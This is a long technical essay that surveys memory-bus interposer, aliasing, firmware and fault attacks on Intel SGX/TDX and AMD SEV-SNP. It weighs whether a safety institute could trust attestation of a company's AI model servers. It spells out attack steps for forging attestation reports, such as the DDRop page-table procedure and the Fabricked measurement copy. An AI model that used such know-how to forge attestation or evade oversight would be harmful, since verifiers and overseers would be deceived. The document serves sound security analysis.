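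The target was an Intel server with DDR4 memory, the generation used with third-generation Xeon processors. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that the researchers slowed the memory bus to 1,333 million transfers per second and captured the traffic with a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. They wrote known values to build the dictionary, then used it on the Quoting Enclave's memory traffic while the enclave signed. This gave them the attestation key, which let them sign a quote about any enclave. The extraction took no more than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

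A stolen EPID key could represent any of millions of processors, but a quote forged with a stolen PCK key identifies the machine the key came from. Keysight still calls WireTap a "break once, run everywhere" attack, because a verifier cannot tell whether a stolen key produced a quote. This is right for a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel machine. A verifier that accepts only a list of trusted machines would reject quotes signed with keys from any other machine. Such a list does not help the safety institute, because it would consist of the company's own servers, and the company can fit interposers to those.

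On 22 October 2025, six days before TEE.fail became public, Keysight wrote that the existing attacks did not directly apply to the newer DDR5 memory or to TDX. The WireTap researchers had been unable to test either because their interposer fitted only DDR4.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail brought the attack to servers with fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, which use DDR5 memory, a faster standard than DDR4. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had put the cost of a memory-tapping set-up at around $170,000. Their attack read the unencrypted addresses on the bus to work out which data an enclave was using. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on the TEE.fail set-up. They built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and bought outdated logic analysers not designed for the purpose.

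Cheap equipment came with limits, and the researchers made up for them by controlling the machine's software:

- Intel requires at least eight memory modules before it will enable SGX or TDX, but the set-up could observe only one memory channel. The researchers worked out how addresses map to modules and modified the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted sat on the module they were watching.
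- Data in the processor's caches never appears on the wires, so the researchers flushed the caches to force it out to memory.
- They also had to know which moment of the traffic to record, so they controlled the enclave's execution step by step and synchronised it with the logic analyser.

The operator of a server has both the physical access needed to fit the interposer and the control of the kernel needed for the software part. A remote intruder could do the software part but could not fit the interposer. A visiting technician might fit one but would still need control of the kernel.

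TEE.fail targeted a key one link higher in Intel's chain than WireTap had. The researchers recovered the PCK from a single signing operation by the Provisioning Certification Enclave, on which SGX and TDX attestation both depend. They could then write a hardware report about a Quoting Enclave that did not exist, put the hash of their own attestation key in it and sign it with the PCK. They could also write in the Quoting Enclave identity that a verifier expects, so the report would pass that check.

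The machine whose PCK was extracted had the status UpToDate, which Intel assigns to fully patched platforms, and a TDX quote forged with that PCK gets the same status. According to Chuang and colleagues, this was the first complete key extraction on a TDX system with that status.

They then tested the stolen key on systems in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month, relies on TDX to stop its operators from cheating. A malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The researchers also broke dstack, a toolkit for running packaged software inside TDX. In an attack much like the one the safety institute fears, they ran a front end for a language model without any TEE protection while it passed attestation for both Intel's processor and Nvidia's graphics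 processor, using a report borrowed from another computer for the Nvidia check.

Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts in SGX, gives all its validating machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key by watching one machine's Secret enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's private data. They needed neither the PCK nor a forged report, so stronger protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not have stopped them.

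### What TEE.fail took from AMD

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, but they did not extract AMD's attestation key. The program used OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, to make ECDSA signatures with constant-time code. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a later paper on AMD's own root secrets, draws the same distinction, describing the attack as extracting a complete PCK on Intel and reopening a ciphertext side channel on AMD.

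The AMD machine had ciphertext hiding enabled, which hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but does not protect against an interposer. Asad and colleagues note that a customer can require ciphertext hiding in the virtual machine's launch policy and can see in the attestation report whether it is active.

The attacker therefore cannot sign a false AMD report with what he got from TEE.fail, but he may not need to. Suppose the institute's model server runs in an AMD machine, with a hash of its connection key in the report's 64 free bytes. If the operator reads the private key from the memory traffic while the server signs with it, he has both the key and a genuine AMD report containing its hash. He can then answer the institute's connections from any machine. Sakurai gives this as one of two ways to defeat a well-built connection of this kind. The other is stealing the attestation key.

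The researchers knew of no use of TEE.fail in the wild when they published, but this is weak evidence that nobody had used it. A passive interposer leaves nothing in the quote for a verifier to find, and the server's owner is the person best placed to install one.

### The vendors' replies

Intel responded to WireTap together with Battering RAM, an attack from the same autumn that alters memory instead of only reading it. It said both attacks fall outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection, citing the 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues. It does not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier normally given to a security flaw. Intel kept the same position after TEE.fail in its own *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*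 (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

The vendors' documents give them a good defense. Intel had published the exact weakness four years before WireTap, and neither company promised protection against someone tapping the memory bus. A customer who read the specifications and rented from a reputable cloud provider got the protection the specifications describe.

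The researchers answer that customers buy these processors to be protected from the machine's owner, who has physical access. BuilderNet and Secret use TEEs so that users need not trust the operators. Many such networks let anyone join with a valid attestation, wherever the machine is. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) likewise objects that secure enclaves are supposed to handle the threat of physical access. Johnson and colleagues described the demand similarly in the paper that Intel cites, writing that most owners of cloud hardware would like to tell customers "we'll host your workloads, but you don't have to trust us".

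The two positions are compatible on the facts but differ over who should bear the consequences. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), users have to trust the place where a confidential virtual machine runs. An attestation quote from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a garage. Because Intel treats the attacks as out of scope, a machine that is open to interposers remains UpToDate, and a verifier that relies on Intel's verdict gets no warning.

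Keysight argues that the exclusion made sense when bus snooping required million-dollar equipment, but not once graduate students could do it on a small budget. That is a strong argument for blockchain networks, where a hobbyist may own the server. The price matters less for the safety institute, because a company that runs large AI models could have afforded the old equipment, so the exclusion was already a problem. For the institute, cheap interposers mainly remove the excuse that only a specialised laboratory could do the work.

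### What a repair would cost

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update the memory encryption engine in current processors through microcode. Protecting existing machines therefore depends on software changes or physical security.

A program can protect itself by combining each sensitive value with a fresh random number, a mask, before writing it to memory. The same value then produces a different ciphertext each time, so an attacker can't look it up in a dictionary. Masking requires more random numbers and memory traffic, and it slows cryptography. Splitting *k* into two random parts that add up to it takes less work but fails here, because an observer who can read both parts can add them. Masking protects only code that has been rewritten to use it. Even if Intel hardened its own two enclaves, every customer would still have to harden any program that handles secrets, as the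 attack on Secret shows.

Some newer Intel processors offer an integrity mode that attaches an authentication code to each 64-byte line of memory. Intel's technical paper (2025) gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in another. The processor stores the code in space reserved for error correction, which requires no extra bandwidth but leaves fewer bits to correct memory errors, making the server less reliable. Intel says this mode adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but makes no such claim for WireTap. The processor computes the code from the ciphertext, the encrypted address, a few status bits and a key. None of these changes when a program writes the same data to the same place again, so a passive observer can still compile a dictionary of ciphertexts.

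To defeat the dictionary in hardware, the processor has to mix a new value into the encryption at every write and keep it for decryption. Storing an 8-byte random number for each 64-byte line would take 128 GB for each terabyte of data and use memory bandwidth. An attacker could still replay an old ciphertext together with its old random number. Preventing both attacks would require something like the integrity tree, with the overhead that made Intel drop it. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on encryption that scales without this overhead and expect interposers to remain a viable attack for the foreseeable future.

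Many blockchain operators have turned to physical security instead, checking that a machine is in a place they trust. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's owner endorsements, which carry a platform identifier that the verifier compares with the one in Intel's certificate. Sakurai built a similar system, TEE Anchor, for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and found that it added about 5 milliseconds to each verification on Intel processors. Alternatives that use a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip, take longer, with one needing roughly 550 milliseconds for a signature from the chip. They also inherit any weaknesses in the module. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, which takes even more work to maintain because members may have to see a machine in person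 and a majority must approve each entry.

These schemes stop an attacker from passing off a server in his garage as one in a well-guarded data centre. Even a stolen PCK does not help him, because Intel's certificate ties it to the identifier of the machine it came from. But the schemes depend on the organisation that signs the endorsement, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach that organisation's machines. An endorsement signed by the AI company would show only that the server belongs to the company the institute is trying to check. The institute would need someone independent of the company to hold the servers or guard them against interposers.

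## False reports from a chip whose key stays secret

An attacker who can make the chip sign a false measurement doesn't need the attestation key. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers did this to AMD and Intel processors, sometimes with a small circuit board and sometimes with software alone. Others let the chip sign an accurate report and then changed the virtual machine.

The forgeries exploit the delay between measuring a virtual machine and signing the measurement. AMD's Secure Processor measures the machine once, while building it, but the machine may ask for a report weeks later. Until then the measurement sits in a page of the server's ordinary memory, encrypted with a key that only the Secure Processor holds and that changes at every boot. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) explains that the same page holds the launch policy, including a flag that permits debugging. When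 the machine asks for a report, the Secure Processor signs whatever measurement the page contains. It can't measure the machine again, because running programs have already altered the machine's memory.

The encryption stops the hypervisor from reading the page but not from overwriting it. Because the encryption is deterministic, an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly if it is copied and later written back to the same address. AMD blocks such replays with the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each 4 KB page and which the hardware checks before allowing an access. This defence fails if the table is wrong, or if two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

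### Two addresses for one place in memory

BadRAM, which researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham published in December 2024, creates such double addresses. Every memory module has a small configuration chip that stores the module's capacity, which the server reads at startup. If an attacker rewrites the chip so that a 32 GB module reports 64 GB, the processor uses addresses with one more bit than the module can handle. The module ignores the extra bit, so each location has two addresses, called aliases. The access table has an entry for each alias. One entry reserves the location for the protected virtual machine, but the other leaves it open to the hypervisor, which can then read and overwrite the ciphertext.

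To forge a report, the attacker starts the genuine virtual machine and copies its encrypted measurement through the alias. He then starts a machine with a back door and overwrites its measurement with the copy, according to a press report reproduced in Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack*. In the safety institute's case, the company would need to run the tested model server only once to collect its measurement.

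*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports that the equipment costs about $10 and that the attacker needs physical access to the module only once. Some attackers need no physical access, because some manufacturers leave the configuration chip unlocked and anyone with administrator rights can rewrite it from the operating system (*Rogue Memory*). In August 2026, researchers from Birmingham and Durham used a script to create aliases on Windows PCs and break the isolation that Windows builds around its most sensitive code. They estimate that the product lines with unlocked chips make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory (Help Net Security, *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver*, 2026). That figure doesn't cover server memory, and the researchers did not attack SEV-SNP, but an operator who buys his own modules can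 choose unlocked ones.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates BadRAM a medium-severity loss of integrity. AMD also added a boot-time alias check, and the attestation report records its completion. Intel's server SGX and TDX already had an alias check, according to De Meulemeester and Wilke.

Checking memory for aliases at boot helps only if the memory behaves the same way afterwards. In October 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham announced Battering RAM, a $50 interposer for DDR4 memory. It passes signals through unchanged during startup, so the server finds no aliases. After the attacker flips a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. On AMD servers, this restores BadRAM's access to protected memory despite the firmware fix.

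The damage to SGX is worse. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM lets an attacker read and write arbitrary SGX memory and use this access to target the attestation keys. With a stolen key, the attacker could sign false reports on any computer. WireTap makes the same forgery possible by only reading the memory traffic.

AMD plans no mitigation for aliasing by an attacker with physical access to the motherboard, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, for the same reason as with TEE.fail. But it fixed BadRAM, which also usually starts with physical access, perhaps because BadRAM sometimes works through software alone and a check at boot could catch it.

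### Old data that still decrypts

Battering RAM redirects memory addresses, which DDR5's redesigned command bus makes impractical. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which attacks DDR5 servers by dropping writes to memory.

The attack exploits the lack of freshness checks. Suppose an address holds the number 5 and a program replaces it with 7. If the write never reaches the memory module, the next read returns 5. Encryption doesn't reveal the problem, because the processor encrypted the 5 and it still decrypts correctly. An authentication code stored beside the data doesn't help either, since the old code matches the old data. To detect the stale value, the processor would need a record of its writes that the attacker can't roll back, such as the integrity tree that Intel gave up.

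The DDRop interposer is a compact board of analogue switches that an attacker can fit in a few minutes. To suppress a write, the board introduces an error into the command. DDR5 modules detect such errors, discard the command and raise an alert, but the board also blocks the alert, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of parts at $159 per system when building ten, excluding assembly labour and development. The board works with memory running at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers only observed memory traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

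An attacker can't do much by dropping writes at random, so De Meulemeester and colleagues targeted writes that Intel's TDX depends on. The hypervisor could redirect a TDX machine's memory if it controlled the machine's page tables, so TDX encrypts them under the machine's own key and lets only the TDX module, a piece of trusted Intel firmware, change them. The attack takes four steps.

1. The attacker launches a virtual machine of his own, containing whatever software he likes. He arranges for a page of memory to hold ciphertext that decrypts, under this machine's key, to page-table entries of his choosing.
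2. The hypervisor gives that page to the TDX module as a new page table. The module writes empty entries to it, and the interposer drops those writes.
3. The processor reads the page, decrypts the stale contents and accepts them as the machine's page table. The attacker's machine can now reach any physical address in the server.
4. It writes to its own control structure, where the TDX module keeps the launch measurement, and replaces the measurement with that of a trusted program.

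When the attacker's machine asks for a report, the TDX module fills in the false measurement, and the usual chain of keys signs the report. Step 3 works every time because the attacker chose the contents in advance.

TDX has a default mode, called logical integrity, and a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which adds the authentication codes described earlier. The stronger mode stops the attacker from tampering with memory encrypted under another machine's key, because he can't produce a valid code for it. But he can still forge his own machine's measurement, because the control structure that holds it is encrypted with that machine's key. When his machine writes a false measurement there, the processor encrypts it with the right key and computes a valid code. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the forgery works in both modes.

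The DDRop researchers demonstrated forged reports only on Intel. They could still interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect there more limited, without giving a reason. Judging by the designs, the reason may be that AMD leaves address translation to the hypervisor and uses the access table to reject improper translations, so planting a false page table would give the attacker nothing he didn't already have. He would have to corrupt the access table instead, and Fabricked does that without touching the hardware.

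### An access table that the chip never set up

Recent AMD server processors consist of several small dies joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. Its routing rules determine whether a request for a given address goes to memory or to a device such as a network card. The right rules depend partly on the motherboard, so AMD lets the motherboard's firmware write some of them at boot. The firmware should then call the Secure Processor to lock them. AMD does not trust this firmware, because the cloud operator can replace it.

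In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) skipped the request to lock the rules and found that the Secure Processor turned on SEV-SNP without checking for the lock. They still couldn't change the rules for memory, because the Secure Processor protects those separately, but they could change the rules for devices. SEV-SNP keeps nothing important there, but the network checked the device rules first for requests from the Secure Processor, even requests for memory.

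The researchers therefore wrote a device rule that covered the addresses of the access table. When SEV-SNP started, the Secure Processor tried to fill the table with safe entries, but the network sent its writes to a device address with no device behind it, and they were lost. Initialisation still returned a success code. The table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand, including the entries that should have stopped the hypervisor from changing the table.

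With the table under their control, the researchers copied the encrypted measurement of an honest virtual machine and wrote it over the measurement of a modified one. The forged report matched the honest one every time. They needed no physical access and no code inside the victim's machine.

The researchers tested only one processor, a 16-core EPYC 9135 of the Zen 5 generation. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they didn't test rented cloud servers, partly because faulty firmware could have disabled the machines. AMD received the report in August 2025 and published the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 in April 2026, with firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 suggest that those chips had the flaw too.

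It is not known whether Intel has an equivalent problem. Its processors check the motherboard firmware's settings with signed modules and microcode whose workings Intel doesn't publish, and Schlüter and colleagues could not run experiments on them. Google's Project Zero reviewed TDX and found no weakness of this kind, but said the missing source code and specifications were an obstacle. AMD has published much more about its platform, which helped Schlüter and colleagues find Fabricked, so the lack of an Intel case is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

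Some motherboards accept only firmware that the vendor has signed, which would have prevented this modification. SEV-SNP doesn't check for that protection, though, and large cloud companies often design their own motherboards. The company in the institute's example could buy a board that accepts any firmware, as the researchers did.

Related attacks soon followed. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BREAKFAST to AMD in September 2025. It tricks the Secure Processor into writing to the control registers of devices on the chip, which switches off the check that keeps outside devices away from protected memory. The researchers used it to forge reports on Zen 4 and Zen 5 in 1 to 25 milliseconds. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes Staleus, which gives the Secure Processor and the main cores inconsistent views of the same memory. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* described a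 new way to corrupt the routing. Fabricked discarded the Secure Processor's writes, but Mior sends both the processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so initialisation passes the processor's checks while the memory protections remain unset.

### Changing the machine after an honest report

Because a report describes only the launch, an attacker can also let the chip report truthfully and then change the virtual machine.

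Intel and AMD both provide a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read a protected machine's memory. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, and a careful verifier rejects the machine if it is. But the debug flag is stored in memory with the machine's other settings, so an attacker who can write there can try to turn debug mode on after the verifier has checked the report.

He can't simply write a 1, because he doesn't have the key that encrypts the flag. Whatever he writes decrypts to something that looks random, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the flag. The chance of success within *n* attempts is

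1 − (1/2)^*n*

or about 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. Schlüter and colleagues tried this with Fabricked and needed 1.97 attempts on average over 1,006 runs, with a mean total time of 1.59 milliseconds. The longest run took 21 attempts. The victim's machine could not detect the failures, so the attacker could keep trying.

DDRop does the same to a TDX machine in the default mode. Once the flag is on, the hypervisor uses Intel's debug functions to copy the machine's memory in readable form, then restores the original ciphertext. The victim's attestation status doesn't change. Here the stronger integrity mode does help, because the flag belongs to another machine and the attacker's writes would have the wrong authentication code.

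StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security disclosed in January 2026, alters a running AMD virtual machine without changing its settings. A program's stack is an area of memory that holds temporary values and the addresses to return to after each subroutine. A register called the stack pointer marks the stack's current end, and AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used the stack engine to shift the pointer inside a protected machine. According to The Hacker News, the attacker flips an undocumented control bit from the hypervisor while running on the second hardware thread of the core that runs the victim. The victim's program then reads the wrong values or returns to the wrong place. The researchers used this to bypass a password check for remote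 login and to run their own code in the protected machine's kernel.

They also recovered an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature. An RSA signer has two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* and a small number *e*. A correct signature *s* of a message *m* satisfies *s*^*e* = *m* (mod *N*). To save time, the signer often computes one half of the signature modulo *p* and the other modulo *q*, then combines them. If a fault spoils only the half for *q*, anyone who has the faulty signature and the message can compute

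*p* = gcd(*s*^*e* − *m*, *N*)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Take *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, so *N* = 55, with *e* = 3 and *m* = 8. The correct signature is 2, since 2^3 = 8. Suppose the fault produces 47, which has the correct remainder after division by 5 but not by 11. Then 47^3 leaves 38 after division by 55, and the greatest common divisor of 38 − 8 = 30 and 55 is 5, which is *p*. Dividing 55 by 5 gives *q*, and the two primes give the private key.

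If the institute's model server used such a key for its connections, the company could impersonate the server, as it could with TEE.fail on AMD, but it would not need an interposer.

AMD tracks the flaw as CVE-2025-29943 and rates it medium. The researchers list Zen 1 through Zen 5 as affected, while AMD's list of server products starts with the EPYC 7003 series, the first to support SEV-SNP. AMD released microcode in July and October 2025, before the disclosure, and scheduled firmware for some embedded processors for April 2026. The researchers advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a core, on machines with high integrity requirements. A customer can disallow hyperthreading in the launch policy, and the attestation report shows the setting.

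### What firmware can repair

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where researchers showed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | One visit to the memory module, or an unlocked module | SEV-SNP | Firmware that checks for aliases at boot |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 interposer and control of the host | SGX, SEV-SNP | None planned by AMD; Intel's integrity mode adds some protection |
| DDRop | DDR5 interposer and control of the host | TDX, server SGX, SEV-SNP | Needs freshness, so new memory-protection hardware |
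| Fabricked | Control of motherboard firmware and hypervisor | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| StackWarp | Control of the hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | SEV-SNP | Microcode |

The institute can set a minimum version to refuse AMD machines that are still vulnerable to Fabricked or StackWarp. It can require a completed alias check to guard against BadRAM.

The fix for Fabricked may be incomplete. Schlüter and colleagues recommend that the Secure Processor verify the lock and then rebuild its own map of memory, which firmware can do. They also recommend that the network route the Secure Processor's memory requests by the memory rules. They couldn't tell whether that needs a new processor, because they didn't know whether the wrong priority came from a hardware bug, a deliberate choice or a lost signal. Mior, which XCA published five months after AMD's advisory, also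 worked by corrupting the routing.

Requiring a newer version number does not stop DDRop, because the attack works on fully patched servers. Intel and AMD both consider it outside their threat models, according to SC Media, as they did TEE.fail. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an outsider could get the brief physical access the attack requires through technicians, tampering during delivery or government compulsion.

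De Meulemeester and Wilke name two lasting remedies. One is stronger cryptography, which Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the processor package, leaving no exposed module or connector for an interposer. That limits how much memory a server can have and prevents its owner from adding more later, a serious drawback for machines that run large AI models.

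## Extracting the secrets fused into a processor

Foreshadow and its successors did not extract the secrets fused into the processor, so an update could give new keys to a machine whose keys had been stolen. Researchers have extracted such secrets from several generations of AMD server processors, and one researcher says he has done the same with a family of cheap Intel chips.

### Why the fuses hold only encrypted secrets

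A fuse in a processor is a tiny conductor on the silicon. Near the end of manufacture, factory equipment burns out some of these fuses with a strong current, and the resulting pattern gives each chip its own secret. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so an attacker can't swap the secret for a known one, but the manufacturer can't replace it if it leaks.

Burnt and intact conductors look different under a scanning electron microscope. According to Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, an attacker with the right skills and equipment can take a chip apart layer by layer and read its fuses. This destroys the chip, but the attacker could then impersonate it to online services. Intel therefore encrypts the secrets as soon as it generates them, which also protects them on their way to the production line, and burns only the ciphertext into the fuses.

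The chip has to decrypt its secrets every time it starts, so it must also contain the decryption key. For SGX this is the global wrapping key, a 128-bit AES key built into the processor's circuitry. In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, an analysis for the confidential-computing firm Mithril Security, Lauverjat notes that Intel has not officially documented this arrangement and that academic researchers pieced it together from Intel's patents. He estimates that reading a key out of circuitry is orders of magnitude harder than reading fuses. But the factory prints every chip of a design from the same mask, so they all contain the same wrapping key. A key unique to each chip would have to go into fuses, where an attacker could read it with a microscope.

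In outline, the processor computes

root key = decrypt(wrapping key, contents of the fuses)

certification key = derive(root key, signer of the enclave, security version)

The root key is the only secret in the second line. If an update raises a machine's security version from 7 to 8, an attacker who has the root key can put 8 into the formula instead of 7 and get the new key. Intel's usual remedy after a leak, TCB recovery, relies on such updates, so it doesn't work against this attacker.

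### Debug access through the management engine

Intel's chips contain a management engine, a small separate computer with its own firmware and unrestricted access to the machine's memory. In 2017 Intel fixed flaws in this engine that attackers could use to reach a debugging state called Red Unlocked. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, this state is meant for hardware developers under contract with Intel. By 2024 Mark Ermolov, who made the Gemini Lake claims, had spent about seven years working his way into protected parts of Intel's processors. His employer is Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the United States put on an embargo list in 2021.

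Debug access alone should not expose the fused secrets. A controller on the chip releases them only to authorised components, and only while the chip is locked. In debug mode it hands out a substitute key that Intel's attestation does not accept. Positive Technologies describes two later flaws that defeated this protection:

- CVE-2019-0090 is an error in the management engine's start-up hardware. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* put it in most Intel chipsets of the preceding five years, and warned that a thief with the chipset key could pass off his own computer as the victim's in EPID attestation. The researchers used the flaw to copy the engine's read-only code on one platform, but the timing was so unreliable that they never built a working extraction of the fuses with it.
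- CVE-2021-0146 lets an attacker disturb the chip's internal voltage so that it returns to the locked state while changes made in debug mode stay in force. The controller then releases the real secrets to a chip that is no longer secure. Ermolov found the flaw with Dmitry Sklyarov and Maxim Goryachy, according to ITPro's *Intel CPU flaw could enable hackers to attack PCs*.

Intel's patches made both flaws harder to exploit but did not remove them. The first demonstration of the voltage attack failed on Gemini Lake, a family of low-power processors, because Intel had disabled the signal-tracing feature that the demonstration relied on. But the weakness was in the power circuitry, which Intel could redesign only in a new generation of chips, and the researchers found another way to read Gemini Lake's secrets.

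### The management engine's fuse encryption key

These secrets belonged to the management engine and were still encrypted. In March 2025 Positive Technologies reported that it had broken this encryption on Gemini Lake and the older Apollo Lake family. It had extracted the fuse encryption key, the management engine's equivalent of SGX's global wrapping key.

The engine's cryptographic hardware stores keys in numbered slots. Firmware can tell the hardware to use a key but can't read it. A setting on each slot determines whether firmware may overwrite part of a key while the hardware is using it, and Intel allowed this for the fuse encryption key. An attacker who controlled the firmware could therefore guess the key one byte at a time. A 16-byte key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try, but guessing each byte separately takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries.

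Positive Technologies speculates that Intel's firmware developers may have believed the protective setting would stop them from getting decrypted data back. This was true of the hardware's hashing unit but not of its encryption unit. According to Intel's documents, the fuse encryption key was never meant to hide the secrets from the engine's read-only code, which has to handle them anyway. The researchers respond that Intel put the encryption key itself at risk, and that key is identical in every chip of a family. They needed to extract it from only one Apollo Lake chip and one Gemini Lake chip, and they published both values.

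In *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), Intel replied that it had mitigated all the flaws involved, which researchers had reported between 2017 and 2021. It said that machines with current firmware are not susceptible if their manufacturers completed the recommended final steps in the factory. Positive Technologies had presented its work as a new way to exploit flaws that Intel had already fixed, but its researchers think patches cannot help chips whose secrets have already been extracted. They point out that many of these discontinued chips still run in embedded systems. They also say that newer platforms have the same flaw in key storage, which would matter if somebody found another way to run code in their management engines.

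Intel's reply is reasonable for a laptop owner worried about theft, but it offers much less to a remote verifier. Someone who wants to forge a report may own the machine, so he can choose one that a careless manufacturer left open, never update it, and take as long as he needs to extract its secrets.

### Gemini Lake's SGX keys

SGX's root keys are stored in a different part of the chip, and Ermolov pursued them separately. On 26 August 2024 he announced that he had extracted the Root Provisioning Key from an Intel processor, and said that the Root Sealing Key was also compromised. According to Lauverjat, a microcode flaw had left copies of both keys where Ermolov could access them.

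Intel pointed out that the extracted key was encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would apply only to the machine it came from. Ermolov agreed that the key was encrypted but, according to CyberMaterial's *Intel Faces SGX Vulnerability Concerns*, thought he could overcome this because he had obtained similar keys before. Most commentary treated the news as minor. heise online noted that the processor was a cheap Celeron, discontinued several years earlier. Lauverjat saw no need for action, but warned that the damage was permanent because nobody can change the fuses. From then on, attestation on these processors depended on the secrecy of the wrapping key.

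On 31 March 2026 Ermolov announced that he had extracted the global wrapping key from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) responded on 8 April that the work appeared to extend research it had already addressed, and repeated its 2024 objections about physical access and missing protections. The issue affects Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, sold as Pentium Silver and as Celeron J and N processors with the identification codes 706A1 and 706A8. Intel no longer regularly services 706A1. It said TDX is not affected.

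If both of Ermolov's claims are true, he can decrypt the root keys of at least one processor and derive any SGX key that it has had or will have. Anyone else with the wrapping key could do the same to another Gemini Lake chip after extracting its encrypted keys. A decrypted root key applies to only one machine, as Intel said in 2024, but a forger needs only one because he can sign any number of false reports with it.

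In its announcement, Intel says the researcher "claims" to have identified the wrapping key, but confirms that such a key decrypts each device's SGX key. On the same day, Intel revised an older advisory on debugging hardware, Intel (2022), to add a new vulnerability, CVE-2026-20709, which it describes as the use of a default cryptographic key in hardware. The advisory credits Ermolov and rates the severity as medium. It scores possible harm to the affected machine's integrity as none and harm to other systems as high, which fits a flaw whose main use is to deceive a remote verifier. Intel gives manufacturers guidance on configuring their machines and says it will provide no further mitigation for these chips.

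The public evidence is weaker than it was for the earlier thefts. The 2024 announcement came with a screenshot, whereas Foreshadow and SGAxe each ended with Intel's own service approving a forged report. No such test with keys from Gemini Lake appears in Intel's documents. Ermolov's record and Intel's decision to assign the claim a vulnerability number make it credible, but a forged report that passes verification would prove it.

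No update can restore trust in a Gemini Lake chip whose root keys have leaked. A verifier also can't tell which chips those are, since the owner of such a chip can sign with the keys for whatever security version the verifier demands. The verifier can then only reject the whole family. Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the processors if their attestation ever broke completely. After the 2026 announcement, Intel changed its certification service for 706A1 to refer to the advisory. It called the changes informational, and its notice doesn't mention revocation.

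The safety institute loses nothing by rejecting the family, because no company runs a large AI model on a Celeron. If the institute accepted any genuine Intel processor, the company could serve users from unprotected machines and use a cheap discarded PC to produce false attestations for them.

Intel's assurance about TDX is correct because TDX exists only on later server processors. But TDX reports depend on an SGX enclave whose keys derive from secrets in fuses, so a similar leak on a Xeon would affect them. Nobody has publicly claimed such a leak. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, so the secrets in today's servers must stay protected for years.

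### AMD's endorsement keys

In SEV, AMD's first version of encrypted virtual machines, each processor had a single Chip Endorsement Key, which the Secure Processor derived from its fuses and which stayed the same whatever firmware it ran. Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert extracted this key from first-generation EPYC processors in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019). AMD had already fixed the firmware flaws they used, but the processors still accepted the older, vulnerable firmware. A dishonest cloud provider could install the old version, take the key and update again. It could then use the key to pose as a genuine SEV machine and read whatever its customers sent.

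Buhren and his colleagues concluded that software fixes alone could not repair these processors and proposed design changes. SEV-SNP's versioned signing keys protect against the 2019 attack because a verifier can refuse a key extracted under old firmware.

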